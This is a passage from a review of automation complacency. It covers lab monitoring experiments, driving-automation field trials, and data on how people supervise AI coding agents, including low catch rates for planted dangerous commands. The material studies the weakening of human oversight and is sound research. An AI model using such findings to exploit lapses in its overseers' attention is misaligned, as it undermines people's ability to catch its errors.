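Manzey and colleagues describe how this process could reinforce itself. Correct advice raises the user's trust in an aid, and the user then puts less effort into checking it. If the aid is reliable, checking less usually saves work without bad consequences, so the user will tend to do it again. The researchers compare this to "learned carelessness", a concept they take from Luedtke and Moebus (2005). Noticing a failure lowers trust and increases checking. Manzey and colleagues assumed that one failure changes behaviour much more than one success does, but a good system may succeed hundreds of times for each failure.

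The loop can lead people to drop checks that are worth making. In the earlier example, a 2-minute check catches 80% of errors, and suppose the system errs on 1% of outputs. On average, one check in 125 finds an error, which would have lost the user 300 minutes. Those 125 checks take 250 minutes and save 300, so the user should keep making them, but 124 of them will seem like a waste of time. A user who skips the checks saves 2 minutes every time and lets an error through once in 100 outputs. If the user hears about only one in five of these errors, perhaps because colleagues deal with the rest, they hear about one in every 500 skipped checks. Fading memory makes this worse, because if a person's estimate of reliability rests on roughly the last 39 outputs, there is a 68% chance that none of them was wrong.

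The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Bailey's students trusted the more reliable system more and monitored it less, which fits the first two steps. But people's use of automation doesn't always match their trust in it. *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Singh, Tiwari and Singh, 2009) describes a process-control experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators soon went back to using the automation after a fault, while their reported trust took several fault-free trials to recover.

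The last step, that the absence of bad consequences strengthens the habit, has the least direct evidence. If it is right, telling people how they are performing might weaken the habit. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews an experiment in which feedback on performance made no overall difference to how many automation failures people detected. But a score is a much milder consequence than a fault that gets worse because nobody noticed it.

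### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented their two experiments as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for four 30-minute sessions. An automated routine monitored the four engine gauges while participants did the other two tasks manually. Each 10-minute block contained 16 gauge malfunctions. When the routine caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

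For half of the participants, the routine's reliability was constant. In every block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some and 9 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. Participants with variable reliability detected 82% of the routine's failures, and those with constant reliability only 33%. These two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people who watched the gauges without automation, while doing the same manual tasks, detected over 70% of malfunctions.

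This difference was large enough to outweigh the benefit of more reliable automation. If the automation catches a constant 87.5% of malfunctions and a person catches a third of the rest, the total is about 92%. The variable routine caught only 72% on average, but if people caught 82% of what it missed in both kinds of block, the total was about 95%.

Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted the result from Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that a person forms on first using a device and that hardens when the device keeps behaving the same way. Langer's conditions for it include routine, repetition and extremes of workload, all of which can occur in a cockpit. On this account, people whose automated routine had constant reliability decided early on how good it was and stopped reconsidering, while people whose routine varied could not settle on a judgment.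 The last 20 minutes of the experiment fit this explanation. The routine stopped working altogether, and the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

Participants detected malfunctions about equally poorly with the 56% routine and the 87.5% routine, which is harder to explain by excessive trust. The 56% routine missed seven malfunctions in every block, or 70 in the first 100 minutes. Someone who caught a third of these had seen the routine fail more than 20 times and could hardly have thought it dependable. These participants may have adopted a way of dividing their attention early in the experiment, without holding any particular belief about the routine. However, each constant schedule had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the level of reliability. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later found such an effect.

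Two features of the procedure probably lowered detection in both groups. The experimenters told all participants to focus on the other two tasks because the gauges were automated, although they also said that the automated routine was imperfect and needed supervision. Missed faults also had no consequences, because the computer corrected them after 10 seconds. Neither feature explains the difference between the groups, but both make the 33% figure a poor guide to performance in a cockpit, where faults can persist and get worse.

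### The part played by workload

In the second 1993 experiment, 16 people monitored the gauges and had no other tasks. They detected nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Constant reliability therefore impaired detection only when people had other tasks to do at the same time.

In the 1992 report, the constant- and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that people with constant automation moved their attention to these manual tasks, because they should then have done them better. But a sample of 24 might have been too small to reveal a small gain. People with constant automation might also have moved their attention somewhere else, which would fit the finding by Bowden and colleagues that automation left air traffic control participants less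 engaged and no better at their remaining work.

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that some of the attention automation frees goes to mind wandering, or thoughts unrelated to the task. They cite an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew simulated approaches and answered occasional questions about what they were thinking. The pilots' thoughts wandered more when the level of automation was higher and they had nothing to do to the system, although they could have used the time to plan ahead.

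Mind wandering could reinforce itself through a loop that doesn't involve trust. In what Smallwood and his co-authors call the cascading model of inattention, a lapse in attention leaves a person with a poorer understanding of the situation, so it holds their attention less well and they lapse more. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency frees the mind to wander or a wandering mind makes a person complacent. The distinction matters for training, because a warning about the system's failure rate might correct excessive trust but would do little to reduce boredom.

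### A single failure, early or late

Participants in the 1993 experiments faced at least two failures every 10 minutes, far more than occur in real flight systems. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last 10 minutes. Participants did a simple monitoring task, a more complex one by itself, or the complex one together with other tasks.

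More people detected the early failure than the late one when they had either the simple task or several tasks. When they had only the complex monitoring task, they detected both equally well. By the last 10 minutes, everyone had watched the automation work correctly for at least 20 minutes. If a run of successes were enough to make people miss failures, detection should have fallen in all three conditions. The decline on the simple task looks more like the ordinary vigilance decrement, a loss of alertness when people watch for rare signals, with or without automation. The decline with several tasks is closer to the complacency reported in 1993, but here too the experiment cannot separate the effect of successes from the effect of time on the task. Because each session gave only one yes-or-no result, a modest decline with the complex task alone could have gone unnoticed.

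Bailey and Scerbo (2007) spread the run of successes over three sessions, again with a single failure. They concluded that complex displays and long experience can severely impair monitoring of a highly reliable system. Their two studies have the same design and conclusion as those in Bailey's 2004 dissertation, so the two publications are probably one piece of evidence. The studies extend the earlier findings to a more reliable system and a longer exposure, but the single-failure result comes from only the nine students described earlier.

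### Looking without seeing

Unlike someone watching gauges, a user of a diagnostic aid gets a clear prompt to check each time the aid gives a diagnosis. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 of the 56 students had one of the three AutoCAMS aids and 14 worked without one. All began with a 40-minute block of manual work. The aided groups then had three blocks in which the aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row before misdiagnosing a nineteenth at the end. The experimenters had told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

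While the aid's diagnoses were correct, the students seemed to use it sensibly. Over the three blocks, they looked at fewer of the parameters that were useful but not essential for checking a diagnosis. They kept opening 93.5% of the necessary ones, with no significant decline. Manzey and colleagues regard this as more efficient, since the students had learned which information they could do without.

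They did skip some steps when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect. Students whose aid carried out repairs by itself skipped these interventions most often. They never had to operate the controls after confirming a diagnosis, and they seem to have carried the habit of leaving the controls alone over to checking.

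When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students (43%) followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02, exact test), but the sample was small, so the true share of aided users who would follow the aid when it is wrong could be anywhere from about 29% to 58%.

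Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, only seven had left out part of the check. The other 11 had opened every parameter they needed, and the parameters plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Even if all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis had checked completely, at most 24 of the 35 students who made a complete check, or 69%, caught the error for this fault. In the earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, those who followed a false diagnosis had checked less than the others, but in this one the amount of checking did not differ significantly between the two groups.

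Students who rejected the aid's diagnosis spent longer on each parameter than they had on earlier faults, as if they had noticed that something didn't fit. Students who accepted it went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that most of these students looked at the readings without taking them in, since consciously weighing the evidence and siding with the aid would presumably have taken extra time too. This resembles inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at.

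The timing data do not prove this. Participants may have taken extra time because they had already spotted the contradiction. Someone could also have seen an odd reading and dismissed it at once. Manzey and colleagues accepted that the evidence was inconclusive and ran a second experiment in which they stopped the simulation and asked participants what they had just seen.

Still, the result changes what we should expect familiarity to do. A person can keep up the routine of checking while putting less and less thought into it, which saves effort without leaving a trace in a log of completed checks. An observer could not have predicted from the students' pace who would miss the error, because in the earlier blocks those who later missed it had spent as long on each parameter as those who caught it.

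### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of failure in a similar process-control simulation. Participants with an aid first had several trials in which it worked perfectly. Then, without warning, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. Both failures made performance worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly made participants take longer to find the fault.

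Earlier experiments had often confounded the type of failure with how much people expected it. In this experiment, both types of failure came as a surprise after the same run of successes, so the comparison is fair. It suggests that people could still diagnose faults after becoming familiar with the aid. They were somewhat slower when the aid gave no diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis kept many of them from trying.

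The last block of Manzey and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. When the students who had used an aid went back to working without one, they diagnosed faults faster than in the first block and about as accurately. The only decline was a slight one in controlling the system by hand, among students whose aid had carried out the repairs. However, all the students who had used an aid knew it was gone and had just seen it fail.

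Missing advice may be harmful when users don't realize it is missing. A user who has a fault to diagnose and gets no diagnosis from the aid can see that the aid isn't helping. But when the routine in the 1993 experiment missed a malfunction, the green light stayed on and nothing alerted the participant to the fault.

### Whether more practice helps

If people miss failures because they are still learning the job, more practice should help. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested this with 120 students who had no flying experience. The students first practiced by hand for 10 minutes and had to detect at least 60% of malfunctions to qualify. Half then trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60 minutes. Afterward, they completed two 30-minute sessions in which the automation caught 25%, 50% or 87.5% of malfunctions. Reliability was constant for everyone, so the experiment does not compare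 constant with variable reliability.

| | Automation failures detected |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes of training | 49% |
| 60 minutes of training | 49% |
| 25% reliability | 59% |
| 50% reliability | 46% |
| 87.5% reliability | 42% |

The extra half-hour made no detectable difference, but individual scores varied so widely that the experiment could have missed a benefit or harm of perhaps 10 percentage points. Singh and colleagues suggest that training with automation built trust and so encouraged complacency. If that were the whole explanation, the students who trained for twice as long should have done worse, but they did not. Half an hour may already be enough for people to settle into a routine. In the 1993 experiment, the effect of constant reliability appeared after about 20 minutes.

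The level of reliability did matter, as people caught a larger share of the automation's failures when it failed more often. Excessive trust in the more reliable automation would explain this, but so would the rarity of its failures. Gouraud and colleagues cite work by Manly and others in which people doing a laboratory attention task without automation also detected a smaller share of rare signals than of common ones.

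Practising by hand beforehand does not seem to help either. In one experiment in Singh and colleagues' 2008 review, people did all three tasks manually for 30 or 60 minutes before the automated blocks, and the longer practice did not reduce complacency. In a similar experiment, longer manual practice lowered people's reported workload but did not significantly improve their detection of failures.

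When the manual practice takes place may matter more than how long it lasts. In a study by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy, which the same review describes, participants worked with automation that had a constant reliability of 87.5%, and some took over the gauges themselves for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In one group everyone did this, and in another only those who had detected fewer than 55% of failures up to then. Detection had been similar across the groups for the first 40 minutes. After the manual work, the participants detected more of the automation's failures. Ten minutes can hardly have taught them much, so the interruption probably helped by breaking a routine, which would fit a problem of habit or attention rather than skill.

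### Whether expertise protects people

The participants in nearly all these experiments were novices, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well. Part of the evidence comes from a follow-up to the 1993 experiments. Pilots performed the flight simulation and missed automation failures much as non-pilots had. They knew what engine gauges are for and why ignoring them can be dangerous, but the simulated automation was presumably new to them. The follow-up therefore shows that experience at the task gives little protection, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of long experience with one system.

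Experts can also follow wrong advice against the evidence of their own senses. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tailplane. The two kinds of icing call for different responses. One aid showed pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid than without one, as long as the information was accurate. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

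Trained professionals, like students, can look at information without taking it in. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded where pilots looked in a flight simulator and found that some looked at the indicator showing which mode the autopilot was in and still acted as though it were in a different one. Radiologists can also be misled by wrong AI advice on images they are qualified to read themselves.

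Schriver and colleagues (2008), however, found that expert pilots paid more attention to the cues that mattered when a failure was present, and that people who did so made more accurate decisions. The students who caught the aid's error differed from those who missed it in much the same way. Expertise may therefore help people recognise a failure once something has caught their attention, without making them more likely to be paying attention when the failure happens.

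## What weeks and months of real use do to monitoring

The experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most, and their participants had no use for the automation afterwards. Field studies follow people for weeks or months while they use a system for their own purposes. Researchers have less control over these studies. They seldom know how often the system failed and can't choose who keeps using it.

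### Four weeks with a partly automated car

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, studied ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also steers. Cameras recorded when drivers handled phones or other electronics and when they took both hands off the wheel. The longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to do these things. With cruise control alone, they did them about as often as in manual driving, or less.

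The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later found errors in the video coding and corrected the figures in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). According to the correction, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. It also gives a 17-fold increase for taking both hands off the wheel, but that figure probably belongs to another comparison. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed a revised version of the same drivers' data. In the last two weeks, the odds of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist were 17.4 times those in manual driving, but only 9.6 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

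Even the lower figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 33. In the highway driving analyzed, the ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for 1.6 hours in the first two weeks and had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of that time, or about half a minute. In the last two weeks, they used it for 1.0 hours and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or just under four minutes.

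*Rinse and repeat*, published in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, added two groups, who drove the same cars after software updates. The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent on distracting activities, including eating, grooming and using electronics.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
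|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist | 2.6 | 3.0 | 25.9 |

In group A (the original ten drivers), distraction with Pilot Assist roughly tripled, but only to about the level of their manual driving. They seem to have been unusually careful with the system only at first. They also became more distracted when driving manually, so part of the change may have come from getting used to a borrowed car with cameras in it. In group B, distraction with Pilot Assist rose well above the manual level. The increase came from activities such as eating and grooming, while the drivers' use of electronics fell.

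Group C was highly distracted with Pilot Assist from the start and hardly changed. But these drivers averaged two hours with the system in the first two weeks, whereas drivers in group A averaged about 16 minutes in the whole month. Group C might have gone through the same change within a few days, which a comparison of two-week periods would not show. Unlike the other groups, group C was also recruited for frequent highway driving and received an introduction to the car that stressed the benefits of the automation instead of its limitations.

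These findings don't establish how much attention the drivers should have paid. As Reagan and colleagues acknowledge, looking at a phone ought to be safer when the car is steering itself than when it isn't, other things being equal. Drivers could cancel out that advantage by looking away more. In 2020, IIHS knew of no field tests or insurance data showing that lane centering added to the safety benefit of adaptive cruise control.

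### Learning to satisfy the attention monitor

Many cars remind drivers to pay attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. If the car's Autopilot system detected no turning force on the steering wheel for a while, the car showed an icon and a flashing light. A driver who did not react within about 15 seconds usually got louder and more urgent warnings. Eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

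Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 total lockouts.

The video suggests that drivers became less attentive, though a manufacturer who saw only the escalated warnings and lockouts would conclude the opposite. Around the initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned roughly how long they could ignore the car and how to clear a reminder by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee.

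This is a real-world version of the problem in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where students opened the right readings without taking them in. The drivers kept performing the action used to measure their attention, but they paid less attention. The sensor also erred in the other direction, since about half of the initial reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

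The researchers coded the video only during the reminders and for 10 seconds before and after each one. At 60 miles an hour, 331 such windows would cover at most about an eighth of the time needed to drive 1,000 miles, so drivers may have behaved differently the rest of the time. The effect on safety is also unclear. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that longer lapses of attention make a crash more likely, but that if short lapses are very frequent, drivers could pay too little attention between them for it to help.

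Experienced drivers also learn where a system is weak. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driving systems about when the automation was switched off. Drivers often took over because they expected it to fail, for example in bad weather or on unusual roads, and some tested new software releases to find their limits. Knowing a system's errors makes this kind of selective monitoring possible. But Nordhoff recruited the drivers through online Tesla communities, whose members are probably more interested in the technology than most owners. The drivers could also describe only the problems they had noticed.

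### Supervising a coding agent

An AI coding agent edits files and runs commands for a programmer, so supervising it is more like monitoring a process than judging a single piece of advice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's own agent. When Anthropic collected the data, users had to approve each action by default but could let all actions run without approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

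Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

Anthropic interprets these trends as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Such a shift would naturally lead to both fewer approvals and more interruptions, even though the first suggests less supervision and the second suggests more. A user who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it and seldom needs to interrupt. Once the steps run automatically, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent partway through.

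The switch to automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't, however experienced they are. If automatic approval then goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9%. Experienced users would be no more watchful than new users who work the same way. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

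Whatever the cause, the interruption rate cannot tell us whether users stop the errors that matter. Let p be the share of turns with a serious error, H the share of those turns that the user interrupts, and F the share of the other turns that the user interrupts. Then

interruption rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F.

Suppose 5% of turns contain a serious error. A user who interrupts 80% of the bad turns and 5% of the good ones interrupts about 9% of all turns. A user who interrupts 9% of turns at random has about the same overall rate but stops only about 9% of the bad ones.

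Users' reasons for interrupting the agent tell us only a little about how well they monitor it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, the category most likely to include catching an error. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude assigned these categories, and the figures combine new and experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably than Anthropic does, stressing that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

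On the other hand, users who stop approving every step may lose little, because they may no longer have been really checking. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an Anthropic announcement promoting an automated alternative to approval prompts, reports that users approved 97% of those prompts. It also reports that 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

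Users may instead be checking the finished code, which the interruption rate doesn't measure. Programmers can run tests and compare versions before they release anything. Anthropic expects a slower or different shift in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, leaving the rest to the agent.

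### Who accepts AI-written code

Data from outside Anthropic mostly cover years of work as a programmer rather than time spent with a particular agent. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, found that senior developers accepted more of its agent's code than junior ones. The acceptance rate rose by about 6% for each standard deviation of work experience. But junior developers accepted more than senior ones when code was completed automatically as they typed.

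Senior developers might be reviewing the agent's work less strictly, but they might also be giving it better instructions. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, they were more likely to plan with the agent before asking it to write code, and people who planned first liked more of its code. Designers, who presumably know less about programming, also accepted code 14% more often than engineers. People can therefore accept more code because it is good or because they can't see what is wrong with it.

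### Why usage data are hard to interpret

People who still use a system after several months differ from the whole group that started. Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users, published on 18 February 2026, covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. These users probably had more work that suited the agent, and may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

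When some users quit, the change in the group's average can look like an effect of experience. Suppose half of new users let the agent run without approval in 10% of sessions and the other half in 40%, for an average of 25%. If all the cautious users quit, the average rises to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The driving study has a similar problem, because some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then decided against it. Reagan and colleagues think these drivers made the difference between automated and manual driving look larger. Comparing each person's later and earlier behaviour would remove much of this bias, but the results would apply only to people who stayed.

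The systems change too. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent was making fewer mistakes, some of the drop in interventions was justified and shouldn't be called complacency. The Teslas in the study by Mueller and colleagues ran 12 versions of the software during the research.

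Better systems may also explain an older result from test drives of autonomous vehicles in California. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes an analysis by Dixit and colleagues in which drivers' reaction times rose with the distance travelled. Growing trust may have made drivers slower to respond. But if the cars were getting better, the later takeovers may have been less urgent, so drivers could take longer.

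Agents also increase the amount of work to review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and estimated that autonomous agents raised the number of changes developers submitted by a cumulative 180%. A developer who submits 2.8 times as many changes but spends the same total time on review has 36% as much time for each, so their review would become more superficial even if their trust in the agent had not changed.

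The most serious gap in the evidence concerns undetected errors. In a usage log, a turn with an unnoticed security flaw looks the same as a turn with sound code, so if users make fewer corrections, the agent may have improved or the users may be paying less attention. Driving studies can at least record inattention on video, but crashes are too rare for a small sample to show how many of them inattention causes. The three groups of Volvo drivers together drove only about 139 hours on highways.

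To find out whether experienced users miss more errors, someone would have to plant known errors in real work or have independent reviewers check a random sample of what users accepted. If serious errors remained in 2% of the work accepted by new users and 4% of the work accepted by experienced users, reviewers would need to check about 1,140 pieces from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they found every error. They would also need to compare tasks of similar difficulty done with the same version of the agent, since the extra errors might otherwise come from experienced users delegating harder tasks.

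## Training with automation failures

Ordinary practice with a reliable aid mostly teaches people that it works. If an aid errs once in 1,000 cases, someone who practises on 100 cases has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. In failure training, instructors therefore make the aid give a wrong diagnosis or fail to report a fault in a few practice cases, and the trainee has to notice the problem and handle it manually.

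An instructor could also simply tell trainees that the aid sometimes fails. All participants in the main experiments are told this, so the experiments compare people who have only been warned about failures with people who have also experienced some. Experiencing a failure might change behaviour because it lowers the trainee's estimate of the aid's reliability, or because it shows what a failure looks like on the screen. The first explanation is more likely in the AutoCAMS experiments, since the participants had already learned to diagnose faults without the aid.

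### False diagnoses in practice

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey with 24 students, those who followed a false diagnosis had checked less beforehand. The experiment also tested failure training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey outline the method from a 2006 conference report of what appears to be the same experiment. One group encountered false diagnoses during training, while the other learned only that the aid might fail. In the later test, the first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

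The training reduced complacency but did not remove it. When the aid indicated no fault, people who had encountered false diagnoses checked the system no more often than the others, even though the aid might have missed something. This finding was exploratory.

It is unclear whether the extra checking prevented commission errors. Five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the false diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them could have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the group without failures. So although the experiment is good evidence that failure training increases checking, it could hardly have shown an effect on commission errors.

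### Missed faults in practice

In the second experiment, also published in 2008, the aid's diagnoses were always right during training, but its alarm failed for some trainees. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the procedure for detecting faults. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to diagnose and repair faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to use the aid in three 20-minute units containing ten faults.

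All the trainees heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid detected all ten faults for the "information group" but missed two for the "experience group". The experience group also had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had done. Without this feedback, a trainee could have overlooked a missed fault and concluded that the aid was perfect. False diagnoses are easier to teach with than missed faults, at least in this simulation, because the alarm stays red after the wrong repair.

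The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers measured how closely participants watched for faults the aid had missed by counting their requests for information in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid indicated no problem. They recorded an omission error if a participant had not responded to a missed fault by the time a reading passed the outer limit of its range.

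| | Information group | Experience group |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Commission errors at the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

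The experience group requested about a third more information, but this difference was only just significant. The difference in omission errors at the first missed fault is more convincing. Going by the percentages, the information group's figure covers only ten people, so probably 8 of 10 made the error, compared with 2 of 11 in the experience group. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, even in groups this small (p ≈ 0.009, two-sided exact test).

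The gap had closed by the second fault the aid missed, because the information group had improved. One failure during the test had helped them about as much as two practice failures had helped the others. In this experiment, the training therefore prevented one overlooked fault per kind of failure, the one that untrained people overlook while they are learning that the aid can miss things. That could matter a great deal if the first missed fault is dangerous. The benefit should also last longer in jobs where people don't find out what they have missed, since they would then learn nothing from the first failure.

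The training had no detectable effect on how people dealt with diagnoses. With 11 or 12 people in a group, a difference of about 35 percentage points in commission error rates could have failed to reach significance, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence on its own. The measure of checking is more informative because it averages over nine faults, and the groups did not differ detectably on that either.

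People who checked more were less likely to make a commission error, which here meant accepting a false diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, the six people who rejected the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, while the 17 who accepted it had checked only 49%. But the people who checked diagnoses carefully were not the ones who watched most closely for faults the automation missed, and people who accepted the false diagnosis were no more likely than others to overlook a missed fault. An instructor therefore can't assume that a trainee who catches every missed fault will also question a bad diagnosis.

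### Why the effect does not spread

Across the two experiments, false diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses but not to watch a silent aid more closely, while missed faults in training had the opposite effect. This difference resembles Meyer's (2004) distinction between compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is trusting that nothing is wrong when there is no warning. Researchers disagree about how independent the two are.

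The pattern is roughly what a sensible learner would produce. Suppose that a trainee begins by treating every error rate as equally likely and keeps separate counts for the alarm and the diagnoses. After k errors in n cases, the expected error rate is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

In the experience group, the alarm missed two of ten faults, so the expected rate of misses is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. For someone in the information group, who saw no misses in ten faults, it is 1 ÷ 12, or 8%. The aid correctly diagnosed all eight faults it detected for the experience group, so the expected rate of false diagnoses is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, compared with 8% for the information group. A trainee who reasoned this way would monitor much more closely when the aid was silent, but would treat its diagnoses much as before.

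Bahner and colleagues consider this ability to tell functions apart desirable because appropriate trust depends on it. It is less desirable when the functions share a weakness. For example, a faulty sensor might keep the alarm from sounding and also feed a wrong reading into the diagnosis. A missed fault would then be a good reason to doubt the diagnoses as well. A trainee who sees only that the alarm failed cannot know whether the functions share a weakness, but an instructor can explain this.

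Bahner and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier process-control study by Muir and Moray (1996), in which distrust of one function spread to others. The kind of failure may also matter. In an experiment on alarm systems, people whose system tended to miss events rechecked often only when there was no alarm. People whose system tended to give false alarms rechecked more both after alarms and when there was none, at least when the risk was high. Practice with false alarms might therefore produce broader vigilance than practice with misses, but it would be a risky way to fight complacency because it might also weaken people's response to real alarms (desensitisation).

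A later experiment tested transfer more directly. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. Depending on the group, the automation detected and diagnosed every fault correctly, misdiagnosed some, or missed some. A week later, everyone worked on the task for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the automation misdiagnosed a fault.

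That fits the earlier finding, and showing people one kind of failure may mislead them about the others. Someone who has seen the aid miss faults but never misdiagnose one might conclude that any diagnosis it gives is right. However, people who trained with perfect automation had just as little reason to doubt its diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't establish that training with missed faults made anyone worse.

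False diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults in this experiment. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues likewise found that wrong advice reduced accuracy more than missing advice. If an instructor has time to stage only one kind of failure with a diagnostic aid, a false diagnosis seems the better choice. Ideally, the course would include a failure of each main function, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. Covering them all takes longer as systems become more capable, and the experiments provide little evidence about transfer within a function, for example from a wrong diagnosis of a leaking valve to a wrong diagnosis of a defective sensor.

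### One early failure during the work itself

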